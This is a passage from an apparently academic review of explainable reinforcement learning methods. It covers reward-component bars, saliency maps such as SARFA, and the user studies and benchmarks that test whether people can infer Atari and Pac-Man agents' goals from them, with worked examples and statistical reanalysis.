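A TRD forecast shows when an agent expects reward, but not what will earn it. Reward-component decomposition shows the sources of expected reward but not its timing, by splitting the Q-value into the amount the agent expects from each source, such as dots, blue ghosts or dying. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing these amounts to people as bars. In the paper's example, a racing agent swerves. Its Q-values show that it preferred to swerve, but not whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle.

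### One Q-value for each source

The method needs a reward that is the sum of several named parts. If *C* is the set of sources and $R_c$ is the reward from source *c*, the Q-value splits in the same way:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q_c$ is the expected future reward from source $c$ alone. The network outputs a $Q_c$ for every action and source, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum across sources.

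Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent earns reward for dots and blue ghosts and loses some for dying. At a junction, its Q-values (invented here) are:

| Source | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| Blue ghosts | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Dying | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| *Total* | *7* | *5* | *+2* |

The agent goes left. The last column, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation, shows that going left has a higher expected reward from dots and a smaller risk of death, but a lower expected reward from ghosts.

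With ten sources, such a chart would be hard to take in, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Add up everything that counts against the chosen action and call the total *d*. The explanation keeps the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than *d*. If $\Delta_c$ is the difference for source *c*, that set is

$$\text{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

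Here *d* is 4. The advantage in dots is 5, which exceeds *d* by itself, so the explanation leaves out dying. If the ghosts on the right were worth 1.5 more, *d* would be 5.5, and the explanation would have to include both advantages, which add up to 6.

A second set contains the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in the first set is necessary. In the changed example, dots alone give 5, which is less than the 5.5 lost on ghosts, so ghosts go in the second set. If the chosen action is no worse than the alternative for any source, both sets are empty.

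### When the bars are wrong

Whether the bars are accurate depends on how the agent learned them. Juozapaitis and colleagues train each source towards the target

$$y_c = R_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s', a')$$

The next action, $a^{+}$, is the same for every source because it is the action the whole agent would take. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), uses the best next action for each source separately. HRA's bars therefore show what the agent could earn from each source if it pursued only that source, and the agent may not be able to earn all of those amounts together.

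In a small grid world, this led an HRA agent to stand directly below a treasure and walk into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. Any other move seemed to leave both the treasure and some gold elsewhere available, so the agent kept putting off the treasure and got neither.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their own rule converges to the correct value for each source when a table stores the Q-values. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid world their network's errors fell almost to zero.

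They also used the bars to debug agents in LunarLander. Near the landing site, one agent's choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which developers add to guide learning, for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. They should have depended mostly on avoiding a crash. In another agent, the bars showed positive values for sources that could only give penalties, and the researchers traced this error to the program that adjusts the network's weights. Both discoveries were useful to people who already knew the reward function. Juozapaitis and colleagues intended these case studies for experts and did not test whether other people could read the bars.

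### Labels that give the goal away

Someone must divide the reward function into named parts before training. Towers notes that few reinforcement-learning environments supply rewards in this form, though support is growing.

The names of the reward sources would nearly give away the answer in the goal-identification test, as they would in a labelled TRD forecast. The Eat Dots agent would have one bar, labelled "dots". The Survive and Lose a Life agents would each have one bar labelled "time alive", positive for Survive and negative for Lose a Life. Removing the labels would not help, because a single unlabelled bar is just the Q-value.

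A fairer test could show each agent's forecast for the same list of events, including events that earn that agent no reward. The Eat Dots agent would have a tall bar for dots and a short one for energy pills. The agent that pursues pills and ghosts would also have a bar for dots, since it eats them on the way. Participants would then have to decide which events were the goal and which were side effects.

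The labels reveal less about an agent's goal when it has several sources of reward. The height of a bar combines the size of a reward with how often the agent expects to receive it, so 20 dots worth 1 point each can produce a taller bar than a ghost worth 10. A reward with a tall bar may also have no effect on a decision. If the agent expects the same number of dots whichever way it turns, dots can't explain the turn. To see what influenced the choice, a viewer has to compare the bars for at least two actions.

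### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 students who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) is an earlier, shorter account of the same experiment.

The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four areas. Each turn, the tank must attack something in one of them. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. It had six sources of reward, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged". With four possible attacks, this gave 24 bars, one for each source under each attack.

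One group of participants saw the reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game. Everyone worked through the same 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each decision, they predicted what the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation if it had one. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words.

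The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's "mental model", meaning their understanding of how the agent works:

| What the description contained | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent acts consistently | 25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than allies | 25 |
| It prefers large targets | 12.5 |
| It prefers healthy targets | 12.5 |
| A finer point, such as that it plans for future rounds | 5 or 10 extra |
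| A mistake, such as that it tries to preserve itself | 2 to 15 off |

Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, independently marked a fifth of the answers and agreed 90% of the time. One of them then marked the rest. Changing the values of the extras and deductions had little effect on how the groups compared.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). This doesn't establish that both were necessary, because a group with one explanation could score almost as high and still not differ significantly from the control. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.086).

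Participants earned 25 points for writing that the agent tried to maximise its score, which is close to identifying a goal. Of those who saw reward bars, 58% (36 people) wrote this, compared with 16% (10 people) of those who did not. But in the groups with bars, the tutorial described them as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", so some of these groups' advantage may have come from this description rather than from the bars.

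The reward bars showed, as the introduction could not, that the agent expected heavy penalties for attacking its allies, even though it never attacked them when it had an alternative. It was trained with a form of SARSA, which learned the value of a policy that sometimes acted at random, and random attacks can hit allies. The random actions stopped after training, but the expected penalties remained. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the reward bars.

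### More information than people could use

People who saw reward bars also reported significantly more mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007, medium effect size).

The group with both explanations also felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict (p = 0.015). Each of the 24 bars they saw had its own five saliency maps, while the saliency group saw only one row of maps for each decision. Because the group with both had more detailed saliency information as well as the bars, it is difficult to know what caused its higher scores or its heavier workload.

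The extra information did not reliably help people predict the agent's next action. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health with each target's status and health, and chose the wrong target.

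The reward bars helped most when the agent ignored an enemy tank, which it did unless the tank was the only enemy. Many people expected the agent to defend a friendly city from the tank. At one such decision, only 19 people predicted the agent's action correctly, and 68% of them had seen the bars. None of the six source labels mentioned tanks, so people may have inferred from the labels alone that tanks didn't matter.

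People with reward bars also paid less attention to the game. Those who saw only bars mentioned the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 of their 14 reasons, compared with 11.6 in the control group. They more often tried to predict the next set of bars. Anderson and colleagues found no clear evidence that this made predictions more accurate, though it could be a sensible way to work out the agent's next action.

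### Reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS summaries

Anderson and colleagues studied one agent with one objective. Septon and colleagues came closer to a goal test in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* by training agents with different priorities and asking people what each agent put first. They ran one experiment with the three Pac-Man agents described earlier and another with four agents that drove on a motorway:

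| Driving agent | Reward for changing lanes | Reward for speeding up | Reward for the right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

All four agents also received −3 for a crash, which ended the episode. For each pair of rewards, participants chose which one the agent prioritised or answered that it was indifferent. The researchers recruited 164 people for each experiment. After removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they kept 127 for driving and 159 for Pac-Man.

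Each participant saw one of four combinations of selection method and display. The program chose moments from the agent's play either with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks important states, or at random. Participants saw each moment as either a video clip or a still image with reward bars. There were eight moments for each driving agent and five for each Pac-Man agent. The groups with bars never saw the agent move, so the experiment compares video clips to still images with bars and doesn't test the effect of adding bars to video.

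The groups with reward bars did significantly better than the groups with video in both experiments, regardless of how the program chose the moments (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving, p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than randomly chosen clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in driving. When people had reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall in either experiment.

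Towers puts the highest accuracy in these experiments at around 60%, where guessing would give 33%. Septon and colleagues show the average for each group in a chart and do not print the numbers. They do print them for two agents whose priorities were close together:

| What people saw | How the program chose the moments | Fast and Furious driving agent | Blue Ghost Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|---|
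| Video clips | At random | 18% | 12% |
| Video clips | HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Still images with reward bars | At random | 44% | 20% |
| Still images with reward bars | HIGHLIGHTS | 55% | 31% |

The researchers suggest that combining the two explanations helps when an agent's priorities are close. The driving results fit this, though the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap (34% to 54% and 41% to 69%). The Pac-Man results don't fit, because with HIGHLIGHTS, people recognised that the agent put blue ghosts ahead of normal pills about equally often with and without bars, and no group did better than 33%. With randomly chosen clips, only 12% were right, so the clips probably misled people. The maze is full of normal pills, so a random clip is much more likely to show the agent eating those than catching a ghost.

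Guessing could also do better than 33%, which assumes that people choose "indifferent" as often as each of the other two answers. Comparing each agent's three priorities in pairs gives 12 questions about driving and nine about Pac-Man, and "indifferent" is correct for only one question in each set. Someone who never chose it and guessed between the other two answers would be right 46% of the time for driving and 44% for Pac-Man, which makes an accuracy of 60% less impressive. The advantage of bars over video doesn't depend on the guessing rate, since all the groups answered the same questions.

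Two more reasons for caution concern the Pac-Man answer key. The game's rewards do not translate directly into priorities, so the researchers worked out the correct answers by watching several full games and looking at the agents' Q-values. The bars also show Q-values, so people who saw them had some of the evidence used to write the key.

The agents also learned the values shown in their bars with HRA, which Juozapaitis and colleagues had found could give misleading values. Septon and colleagues checked that splitting the reward did not harm a driving agent's performance, but this doesn't show that the bars were accurate. A source with a large reward should still tend to have a tall bar, so participants could often have ranked the agent's priorities correctly even if the agent would never collect the amounts shown.

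Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have been "too suited for our experimental task". Participants had to rank sources of reward, and the bars showed an amount for each. In Pac-Man, participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they mostly had to compare bar heights.

Reward bars give the value of an alternative action but do not show what the agent would do after taking it. In *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (2023), Septon, Amitai and Amir combined the bars with "contrastive highlights", an explanation of individual decisions that uses ideas from policy summaries. People did significantly better with the combination than with either explanation alone. Showing behaviour may therefore make reward bars more useful if it includes the alternatives the agent is choosing between.

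### Comparing these results with the four-option test

It is tempting to put Septon and colleagues' 60% above the 53.0% that Towers and colleagues found with video clips. But the three experiments measured different things:

| | Anderson and colleagues | Septon and colleagues | Towers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Describe how one agent works | Say which of two rewards an agent puts first | Choose an agent's goal |
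| Possible answers | Free text | Three | Four |
| Evidence about each agent | 14 decisions | Five or eight moments | One screen and its explanation |
| Result | Points on a scoring scheme | Share of comparisons correct | Share of goals correct |

Anderson and colleagues' scores have no guessing rate. For the other two, one could try to correct for guessing by calculating how much of the distance from the guessing rate to a perfect score people covered. With a guessing rate of 33%, the 60% score covers (60 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 40% of the distance. The score for the video clips covers (53 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 37%. But if the guessing rate for the 60% score is 45%, that score covers only 27%, which is less than the video clips.

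The tests would not be equivalent even if researchers agreed on a guessing rate. A person can compare two rewards correctly without knowing all of the agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues' participants also saw several moments from each agent's play and knew which rewards to compare. Their bars were labeled with the names of those rewards, unlike the TRD forecasts. To compare reward bars fairly with video clips, researchers would have to use both to explain the same agents and ask the same questions.

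### Splitting reward by source and time

Splitting the Q-value by source hides when rewards will arrive. A bar of −2 for dying could mean a small chance of death in the next few steps or a larger one much later. In a TRD forecast, which mixes the sources, a reward for a dot and a penalty for dying at the same step can partly cancel out. In their 2024 paper on TRD, Towers and colleagues suggested that future work could combine the two methods, and Towers sets out how in the thesis. The Q-value becomes a sum over both sources and timesteps:

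$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma^{n} R_{c,t+n} \;\middle|\; S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

The network would need an output for every combination of reward source and timestep, and training would reduce the error in each output. Towers expects this to be most useful in areas such as robotics, where developers want to see how an agent trades one kind of reward against another over time.

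Such an explanation would contain 246 numbers for each action in Anderson and colleagues' game, given its six sources and a TRD forecast of 40 timesteps plus a remainder. Some of their participants felt overwhelmed by 24 bars and the accompanying saliency maps, so a combined chart for non-experts would have to leave out most of the numbers. One way to do this is to use the minimal sufficient explanation to select the sources that decided the choice, then show the timing for only those.

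*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* came out in January 2025, five months before the thesis, and its method can split its forecasts by source. The split requires the total reward to be a weighted sum of the components.

*TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain agents, splits the Q-value in both ways without retraining the agent. A language model identifies the parts of the reward function from its Python code and rewrites the code to return each part separately. The system then simulates what happens after an action and records the rewards. Nobody has to divide the reward function by hand beforehand, but the method requires the function's code and a simulator.

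A simulation shows what the agent would earn, which may differ from what it expects. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' game expected penalties for attacking allies, even though it would almost never attack them. A simulation of its play would show few of those penalties, so a developer who relied on the simulation could miss the error in the agent's Q-values.

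## Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the game screen in which the parts that most influence the agent are brightest, whereas reward forecasts and reward bars show what the agent expects to earn. In the Ms. Pac-Man test, people using saliency maps identified the agent's goal 22.5% of the time, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. The method used to make those maps had earlier helped chess players find the right move.

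### Hiding part of the screen

Perturbation saliency is one way to find out which parts of the input influence an agent's decision. A program blurs or covers a small part of the screen, gives the altered screen to the agent and records how much its outputs change. It repeats this all over the screen and colours each spot according to the size of the change. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works even when nobody can look inside the network.

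Methods differ mainly in how they measure the change. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) compared all the agent's outputs before and after altering a spot in the image, so a spot counts as salient if it affects any action. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues hid whole objects and measured only the fall in the Q-value of the chosen action.

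In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue that both methods mark parts of the input that have little to do with the agent's decision. In their chess example, White's best move is to trap a rook and a queen with a bishop. Both methods mark White's own queen, which plays no part in the trap, because without it White would be worse off whatever the move. Greydanus and colleagues' method also marks one of Black's pawns, whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the best move.

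### How SARFA scores a feature

Puri and colleagues developed SARFA, the saliency method used in the goal-identification test. It gives a feature a high score if hiding that feature makes the chosen action less attractive relative to the other actions (specificity) but barely changes how those other actions compare with one another (relevance).

To measure specificity, SARFA turns the Q-values into probabilities. If $\hat{a}$ is the chosen action, *s* the original screen and *s′* the altered one, then

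$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

A feature that raises or lowers every Q-value by the same amount has a Δp of 0, which deals with White's queen.

To measure relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and calculates probabilities for the rest:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat{a}} e^{Q(s,a')}} \quad \text{for } a \neq \hat{a}$$

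It then finds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities after and before the change. This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and it is 0 when they are identical. SARFA converts the divergence into a number *K* that falls from 1 towards 0 as the divergence grows:

$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

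The feature's saliency is the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can go left, right or up, and she chooses left. The Q-values here are invented.

| Screen | Left | Right | Up | Probability of left | Δp | *K* | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.60 | | | |
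| Dots on the left hidden | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Ghost above hidden | 1.79 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Hiding either the dots or the ghost halves the probability of going left. Without the dots, right is still three times as probable as up, so *K* stays at 1. Without the ghost, up becomes nearly four times as probable as right. The divergence is then 0.63, which lowers *K* to 0.61, so the ghost gets a lower score than the dots.

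The older measures would score this decision quite differently. Iyer and colleagues' measure gives the dots 1.25 and the ghost 0, because hiding the ghost doesn't change the value of going left. The ghost would therefore not appear on its map. Greydanus and colleagues' measure, applied to these probabilities, gives the ghost 0.16 and the dots 0.07, so the ghost would be the brightest thing on its map.

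SARFA's scores also depend on the size of the rewards. If every reward were a tenth as large, the Q-values would be too, and the agent would make the same choices. But the probabilities would be much closer together, and the two scores would fall to 0.055 and 0.053. The relevance measure would then make almost no difference to the map.

### Maps that help people solve chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 40 chess players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000, roughly the level of good club players. Each player tried to solve 15 puzzles. The puzzles came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

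| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with maps from the other two methods. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. The paper's text describes the remaining method's maps as "marginally better" than none, but players who saw them solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

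The paper gives no significance tests. If the puzzles were split evenly, each condition had about 150 answers, and SARFA's advantage over no map would be nearly three standard errors. That calculation ignores that each player gave several answers, but the advantage is probably real.

A puzzle is a good setting for such a map. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than the players, so a good map was in effect a hint. The players already knew the rules and that the goal was to win. If the map highlighted a rook and a bishop, they could look for a strong move involving those pieces and check it by working out what would follow.

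Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man test knew which parts of the screen affected the agent's move and had to work out the agent's goal from that. They had no way to check their answers.

### The same map for opposite goals

A saliency map shows that a ghost matters to the agent but not whether the agent is trying to catch it, avoid it or be caught by it. The junction from the beginning, where Ms. Pac-Man can go left to two dots, right to an energy pill or up into a ghost, is an example. The table applies SARFA's formulas to that junction's Q-values, assuming that hiding the ghost would leave an empty corridor.

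| Agent's goal | Move | What lights up | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | Left | The two dots | 0.59 |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | Right | The energy pill | 0.33 |
| Survive | Left | The ghost | 0.19 |
| Lose a Life | Up | The ghost | 0.49 |

The Survive and Lose a Life agents have opposite goals, but the ghost is the only object that matters for either goal. The ghost's saliency score is higher for the Lose a Life agent, but a person who sees only one map has nothing to compare it with. If the program scales each map so that its brightest spot has full colour, the two maps look the same.

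The other two maps are informative, at least in this simple case. Someone who read all four perfectly and guessed between Survive and Lose a Life would be right 75% of the time. Participants scored far below this, and real maps are likely to be less helpful than these for several reasons.

An agent with any of the first three goals has to watch for ghosts, so the map can highlight ghosts for all three. SARFA also hides one small area at a time. Hiding a single dot in a long row may hardly affect the agent's decision, so the row could stay dark even if the agent is moving in order to eat it. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that treating features separately can produce incorrect maps, and that SARFA can't show the importance of something's absence, such as an empty square in chess. Similarly, the Survive agent may be heading for a corridor because it has no ghosts, but the corridor contains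 nothing for SARFA to hide.

The specificity measure also removes good evidence about an agent's goal. If all the dots on the far side of the maze vanished, an Eat Dots agent should expect less reward whichever way it turned, while a Survive agent might expect just as much as before. But SARFA gives those dots a score near 0 because the loss is about the same for every action. Puri and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted to explain a particular move.

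Eleven participants commented on the saliency maps, and three of them had trouble seeing the pictures or the colours. One wasn't sure whether the agent was "identifying places to escape to, or items". Another wrote that a map could mean several things depending on where the ghosts were. A third didn't know how to interpret a map that highlighted Pac-Man herself. One complained that the maps showed no order of movement, "just an average of all movements". This last comment suggests a basic misunderstanding, since each map concerns a single decision.

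Two other kinds of map could supply some of what is missing. *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (2023) describes an agent with a second network that assigns a purpose, such as "hovering", to each action. The paper draws a separate map for each purpose, so the viewer sees a reason along with the highlighted area. In a goal test, though, the name of the purpose could reveal the answer. Towers used the reward forecasts described earlier to draw maps in Breakout for the reward expected at particular future timesteps. Comparing the map for the next step with the map for 40 steps ahead shows which parts of the screen matter later. The goal-identification test included neither kind of map.

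### Whether people mistook one goal for another

The table shows how often participants who saw a saliency map gave each answer, with correct answers in bold. The accuracies come from the published counts.

| Agent's true goal | Answered Eat Dots | Answered Energy Pills and Ghosts | Answered Survive | Answered Lose a Life | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | **27** | 30 | 22 | 23 | 26.5% |
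| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | 25 | **21** | 33 | 20 | 21.2% |
| Survive | 23 | 33 | **27** | 16 | 27.3% |
| Lose a Life | 37 | 22 | 25 | **16** | 16.0% |
| *Times people gave this answer* | *112* | *106* | *107* | *75* | |
| *Share of those answers that were right* | *24%* | *20%* | *25%* | *21%* | |

For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently mistook each goal for a particular other one: dots for pills and ghosts, pills and ghosts for survival, survival for pills and ghosts, and losing a life for dots. They suggest that the features people consider important for a goal differ from the ones neural networks use. A person who sees dots light up would then assume the goal is to eat dots, even if the network used them for something else.

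This would be an important finding if it were right, because a map that misleads people is worse than an uninformative one. But some of the differences are small. For the Eat Dots agents, 30 answers were "pills and ghosts" and 27 were correct. If people had chosen among the four answers at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time ((3/4)⁴).

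A chi-squared test can assess the whole table at once. It compares each count with the number expected if people gave the same mix of answers whatever the agent's goal. People answered Eat Dots 112 times out of 400, or 28% of the time, so the 100 questions about the Lose a Life agent should have produced about 28 such answers. They produced 37. If *O* is the observed count and *E* the expected one, the test adds up the squared differences over all 16 cells:

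$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Towers and colleagues do not report this test, but their published counts give a total of 12.3 for the saliency maps, with 9 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a total at least that large about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2). The same calculation gives 209 for the video clips and 105 for the reward forecasts, and chance alone would almost never produce a total above 30. The saliency answers are therefore compatible with people ignoring the maps, and they provide no good evidence of a consistent mistake.

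The most striking count is the 37 answers of Eat Dots for the Lose a Life agent, but one cell out of 16 will often look unusual by chance. The difference has a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant at the 5% level if someone had predicted this mistake in advance, but nobody did. Like the earlier calculations, the test also treats the answers as independent, although one misleading map could have produced several of the 37.

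The result doesn't prove that people ignored the maps, since they may have studied them carefully and found nothing that distinguished the agents. Maps of different screens may also have misled people in different directions, producing mistakes that would average out in the table. Towers and colleagues have published the individual answers, so other researchers could check each screen for such patterns, although there are only five answers per question. Taking longer does not seem to have helped, since the times for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.63).

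### Saliency maps combined with gameplay

Showing a saliency map alongside the agent's behaviour might help if the problem is that the map has no direction. Huber, Weitz, André and Amir (2021) added saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS summaries of Ms. Pac-Man agents and studied people's mental models of the agents, their trust and their satisfaction. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, cite that study among the evidence that simply showing people saliency maps may not be enough as a final explanation. Consistent with this, saliency maps had no significant effect on people's understanding in Anderson and colleagues' strategy-game experiment.

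Iyer and colleagues had more encouraging results with an easier task. Their participants watched a clip of Pac-Man, judged whether a set of saliency maps belonged to it, and explained Pac-Man's movements if they thought it did. They also predicted his next move. The researchers concluded that people could connect the maps with the right situations. In one example, 60% of those who saw maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down towards the pellets.

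People can match a saliency map to a clip without knowing the agent's goal, because the same objects appear in both. The prediction task is closer to judging the agent's goal, but participants could reasonably assume that Pac-Man's goal was to collect pellets. In Towers and colleagues' test, that assumption would have been right for only one agent in four.

### Whether a map is true of the agent

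People can have trouble drawing inferences from a saliency map even when it is accurate. A map may also be wrong about what influences the agent.

Puri and colleagues checked SARFA against human judgement. Three chess experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA matched their choices better than the two older methods did, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Huber and colleagues point out that this measures whether a map matches people's judgement, not whether it matches what the agent uses. Someone debugging a faulty agent needs the map to show what the agent uses, especially when no expert would use it.

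Huber and colleagues therefore tested five perturbation methods on the agents themselves. They trained DQN agents on four Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, and drew maps for 1,000 states of each game. Then they obscured the whole screen, either in black or with random noise, and uncovered about 1.2% of it per step, starting with the pixels that the map marked as most important. If the map is right, the agent should quickly regain its preference for its original action. The table gives the scores for Ms. Pac-Man; higher is better.

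| Map | Screen obscured in black | Screen obscured with noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, hiding features in black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurring features | Close to the random map | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black, SARFA was the best of the five methods at finding the pixels behind the agent's choice of action. With noise, the same maps did worse than random ones. Blurring features instead of blacking them out reversed the pattern. A map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one particular way of hiding things, and a researcher could get a quite different map by choosing another. Towers and colleagues do not report which one they used. (The benchmark's appendix also prints *K* as the divergence itself instead of 1/(1 + *D*), which would reward a feature for disturbing the alternatives. If this is more than a misprint, the scores belong to a different method.)

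The benchmark also confirmed that SARFA leaves out information about how well the agent is doing overall. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked the score display, though maps from the other methods regularly did. The researchers recommend SARFA for explaining why an agent prefers one action, and other methods for explaining how good the agent estimates its situation to be.

Other types of map also depend on the researcher's choices. For an earlier survey, Towers compared perturbation maps with Grad-CAM, which calculates saliency from inside the network, and found that they looked very different for the same agents. Grad-CAM's maps also changed depending on the layer used. In Breakout, the map from the first layer highlighted the ball, the second included the bricks, and the third seemed to pick out the edges of the scene. Towers used the second layer because its map highlighted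 more of the screen and was easier to see. Those are sensible reasons for a survey, but they don't show that the second layer best describes the agent's decision.

### Stories about what the agent is doing

People also tend to infer more from a map than it shows. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

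Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game and drawing new maps. In Breakout, agents are known for digging a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. One map was bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the brightness did not reliably follow the tunnel and depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

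The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game much like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to choose its route. The researchers changed the score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps or fixing it for the whole game. The changes hurt the agent's play by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same, so a person looking only at the maps could not have known which changes made the agent play worse.

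The last test is the most relevant to Ms. Pac-Man. Enemies seemed brighter on the maps when they were close to the player, but the researchers found almost no relationship between brightness and distance over 1,000 frames. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away made no clear difference either, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. These agents and maps were of different types from those in the goal test, but a participant who saw a bright ghost beside Ms. Pac-Man could easily have assumed that the agent was watching for danger.

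Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test by experiment. Participants in the goal test could not run experiments, such as moving a ghost to see what the agent would do, so they had to treat the map itself as the evidence.

### Attention tracked across training

More recent work does find traces of the reward function in saliency maps, but only after combining many of them. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency on each object, such as a ball or a paddle, and average the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs to get a profile of how an agent divides its attention. They repeat this throughout training and check the profiles against the agent's behaviour. Their main saliency method traces influence backwards through the network, and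 they reproduced the key results with three other methods.

One of their experiments resembles the goal test. They trained agents on versions of Pong that looked alike but had different rewards. Two of the versions had a second ball. In one, the second ball did not affect the reward, and in the other, the agent also earned a reward for hitting it with the paddle.

Agents that earned nothing from the second ball paid most attention to the first, while agents rewarded for hitting the second shifted their attention to it. With 50 agents of each kind, the profiles separated the two groups almost completely (R = 0.97, where 1 is complete separation). When 20 agents of each kind had to choose between the balls, they mostly went for the one they paid more attention to. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change this.

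So saliency can contain information about an agent's goal. But the researchers compared averages across many agents whose rewards they knew, and did not ask anyone to identify a reward from a single map. Attention was also an imperfect guide to reward, because agents that got no reward for the second ball still attended to it somewhat and sometimes went after it.

Attention also varies between agents with the same goal. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Atari games with four learning algorithms. In Breakout, agents trained with two of the algorithms, including DQN, gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while agents trained with the other two gave about 20%. This difference in attention reflected a difference in what the agents relied on. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the first two kinds of agent failed almost completely during much of training,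 while the others played as before.

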